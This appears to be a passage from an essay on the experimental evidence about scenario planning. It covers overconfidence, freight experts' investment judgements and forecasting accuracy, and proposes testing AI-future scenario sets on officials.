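Most of the evidence in favour of scenarios concerns overconfidence. According to *Unpacking the Future*, when people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value, the range typically contains it only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. Overconfidence also appears outside the laboratory. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid more than 6,000 American firms for accurate sales forecasts, but the forecasts were still too precise, especially those from smaller firms.

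In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), business students forecast quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's market share. They gave a 90 per cent range before and after a scenario exercise, and their ranges became wider. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios counteract one bias with another. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely (the conjunction fallacy), and people then widen a range of estimates that was too narrow. If he is right, the experiments on distortion and those on benefit may be measuring the same effect. Whether it helps depends on how overconfident people were beforehand and how far the stories move them.

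Nobody can tell this from the width of a range alone. A standard score for 90 per cent ranges adds the width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside, and lower is better. Suppose a company's market share turns out to be 34 per cent:

| Range given | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 10 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 90 |
| 10 to 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

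A scenario exercise helps a manager if it moves her from the first range to the second, but leaves her slightly worse off if it moves her to the third. If researchers report only that the ranges widened, readers can't tell which happened.

Some studies looked at decisions instead. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that using scenarios made students less prone to framing bias, which is choosing differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as lives saved or lives lost. The students also rated their decisions as better, though people may well say that after any exercise that takes effort. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning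 one, although the effect depended on how well they had done before. But in a market where the old strategy still worked, the same exercise might have cost players money.

### Freight experts with a scenario each

The best evidence about experts comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. They ran day-long workshops for three American transport agencies, which invited company executives, public planners and others who knew the region's freight. Each workshop used three or all four of the scenarios they had built from a two-by-two grid.

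Before the workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make certain investments, such as highways or rail lines, for the next 30 years, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario, and its members divided 100 points among the investments that would be most useful in it and vetoed any that would be wasteful. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

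The experts' confidence in individual judgements shifted but did not fall overall. At an ocean port, they changed either the recommendation or their confidence in it for 198 of 285 judgements between the first and third rounds, but their average confidence was 81.1 per cent before and 81.4 per cent after. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of 343 judgements changed, again with no significant change in the overall pattern of confidence.

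Working with a single scenario in the morning session shifted the port experts' judgements of investments. When they changed their judgement of an investment that suited their scenario, it became more favourable in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in their scenario, 69 per cent of changed judgements became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent of all changes. The experts changed only 37 per cent of the judgements they had been certain of at the start, compared with 71 per cent of judgements overall.

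These shifts are a little worrying because the scenarios were assigned at random. Experts who were given a future with booming ports learned nothing about whether ports would boom, but they tended to become keener on port projects. Some of the change may have been justified, since discussing a scenario can reveal uses for a rail line that nobody had thought of. But a minister who reads only Take-Off could shift in the same way, without hearing about the other scenarios as the experts did in the afternoon session.

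In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from specific projects, the least flexible, to a general fund that the agency could spend later. After the experts saw all the scenarios, support for the specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This shift seems a sensible response to uncertainty, but the experts may also have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for, since they had spent a day on uncertain futures and the questionnaire pointed out which options were flexible.

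None of the workshops had a comparison group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice for their plans. Some people change their answers when asked a question twice, so we don't know how many of the 198 changed judgements at the port were due to the scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues add that the experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and that firms like Shell use scenarios continually, which may have different effects from using them for a single day.

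### More confidence, worse forecasts

Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol (1987) gave people past sales figures along with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students to forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a comparison group that had read none. Schoemaker found the opposite. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the comparison group might explain the difference, or that Schoemaker's students, who had picked their own issues, knew more about what they were forecasting.

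In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students in Turkey 20 weeks of invented demand figures for six phones and tablets, and asked for a forecast for week 21. Demand varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast and the researchers could measure accuracy exactly. One group had only the figures. The other two also read a good and a bad scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

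| Group | Average error (units) | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild pair | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong pair | 23.4 | 643 |

The sales figures come from a second task, in which the students divided a limited production capacity among the products. The best possible plan would have sold 696 units, which a student could have achieved by making 125 of each product. A commercial forecasting program that used only the past figures had an average error of 10.7.

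The scenarios made forecasts worse by increasing the influence of the latest figure. People who forecast from a graph already give too much weight to its last point. For products with fairly steady demand, each unit by which demand in week 20, the last week on the graph, was above average raised the students' forecasts by about 1.06 units without scenarios and 1.52 with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students whose graph ended high believed the good scenario and discounted the bad one, while those whose graph ended low did the reverse, so the scenarios reinforced what the students already expected.

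The scenarios also did not make the students less overconfident. All but six of their 408 estimates implied that demand varied less than it did. Students who got scenarios still rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness, which is a good reason not to judge a workshop by participants' feedback.

The experiment is a slightly unfair test of scenarios. For one phone, the good scenario describes its features and favourable reviews, and the bad one describes a dispute with a supplier. Both could be true at once, and a real manager should take such news into account. But Goodwin and colleagues had generated demand without regard to either story, so any student who used the stories was bound to do worse. The result shows the harm done by stories that contain no information about the outcome. AI scenarios usually contain some, but readers can't easily tell how much.

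### What might explain the disagreement

The World Economic Forum (2023) attributes the mixed results on overconfidence to differences between the scenario exercises, and expects scenario planning to remove the bias if people practise it "skilfully". The explanation is probably right, but the prediction is hard to test because a defender can blame any failure on a lack of skill. Four more specific differences between the exercises are easier to examine.

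In the freight workshops, a single scenario shifted opinions towards the investments that suited it. Several scenarios can balance one another, but only if people take them all seriously, and presenting them together does not guarantee that. The freight experts heard other groups defend the rival scenarios in person, whereas the Turkish students read two paragraphs on their own and apparently ignored one of them.

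**Moderate or extreme content.** The Turkish students did equally badly with mild and strong wording. But in an online experiment with 264 graduates, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording of the *task* can matter a good deal.

The participants, all native English speakers, looked at diagrams of the forces behind house prices in Britain and covid deaths in England. The researchers then asked each participant for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low future values, depending on the group. For house prices, the gap between high and low averaged about £76,000 for probable values, £91,000 for plausible ones and £193,000 for surprising ones. For monthly deaths, the gaps were about 5,100, 7,400 and 25,000, although a few very large answers inflated the last figure.

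Asking for "plausible" values produced only slightly wider ranges than asking for "probable" ones, and for deaths the difference could easily have been due to chance. A team that limits its scales to plausible outcomes, as GO-Science does, may end up close to what it already expects. The exaggeration in an ideal type probably works more like asking for surprising values. But Derbyshire and colleagues did not check whether the wider ranges were more accurate, and their participants were not experts.

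Moderate scenarios can also help persuade a committee. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, studied teams that present a best and a worst case for a project's cash flow. When the two cases were close together, decision-makers had more confidence in the team's expertise and were more likely to choose an ambitious project. A team that presents a narrow range can therefore look competent even if it has underestimated the uncertainty.

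The people who benefited from scenarios had often done some of the work themselves, like Schoemaker's students and the players of the business game. Those who became more confident without becoming more accurate had mostly read scenarios written by someone else. This fits the common claim that the value of scenarios is in making them. But the studies also differed in participants, tasks and measures, so the pattern is only suggestive. A fair test would have some people build a set of scenarios and others read the same set.

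Schoemaker looked at the width of ranges, Schnaars and Topol at confidence and accuracy, and Phadnis and colleagues at recommendations. One of these can change without the others. A planner may choose a more flexible investment but remain just as sure of the choice, as the freight experts did on average. For scenarios that are not presented as predictions, better decisions would be the most relevant result, but they are the hardest to measure because the outcome may be 30 years away.

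### The nearest tests of exaggerated end states

The experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* most closely resemble reading an ideal-type set. Participants forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some had seen only that scenario, and others had also seen its opposite. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts, which were more optimistic for the best case and more pessimistic for the worst. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, since it described a different future from the one they were asked to assume.

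If the same happens with AI scenarios, someone who reads Singularia alongside Paperclipalypse will expect more from the first and fear more from the second than people who read only one of them. The effect would also distort conditional forecasts. For example, an economist who estimates unemployment in Take-Off just after reading Slow Burn might give a higher figure than one who read only Take-Off. Forecasting panels could check for this by varying which scenarios each member sees.

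The freight workshops are closer in another respect, because their scenarios shared a set of dimensions and the experts compared plans across the scenarios. But those scenarios were meant to inform real investments, not to be pure types. No experiment described here combines opposite extremes, several shared dimensions and a decision.

Recent work on AI and scenarios does not directly test whether scenarios improve or distort judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and another was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. The texts also differed in author, argument and subject, so even a clear difference in the experts' reactions would not show that the scenario caused it.

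*The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to produce scenarios about other subjects. Its two experiments, one on science funding and one on the cybersecurity of satellites, compared personalised interactive scenarios with a text by an expert and with an unrelated interactive story, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers aimed for 300 people in each group, and report that the personalised scenarios made distant policy risks feel close. Their main hypotheses were about closeness and attitudes, not accuracy. People may give a risk that feels close the attention it deserves or too much, and they can't tell which from the feeling.

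A direct test of an AI set would not be very expensive. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred officials to read nothing, read one of the British scenarios, read all five, or build a set from the same six dimensions. All the officials would then give 90 per cent ranges for a dozen quantities whose values will be known within a year, such as the length of software task that AI can complete. They would also estimate the chance of a few outcomes with and without a stated cause, and choose between a fixed and a flexible version of the same policy. Researchers could score the ranges a year later, but they could check immediately whether the scenarios had made the paired estimates less coherent.
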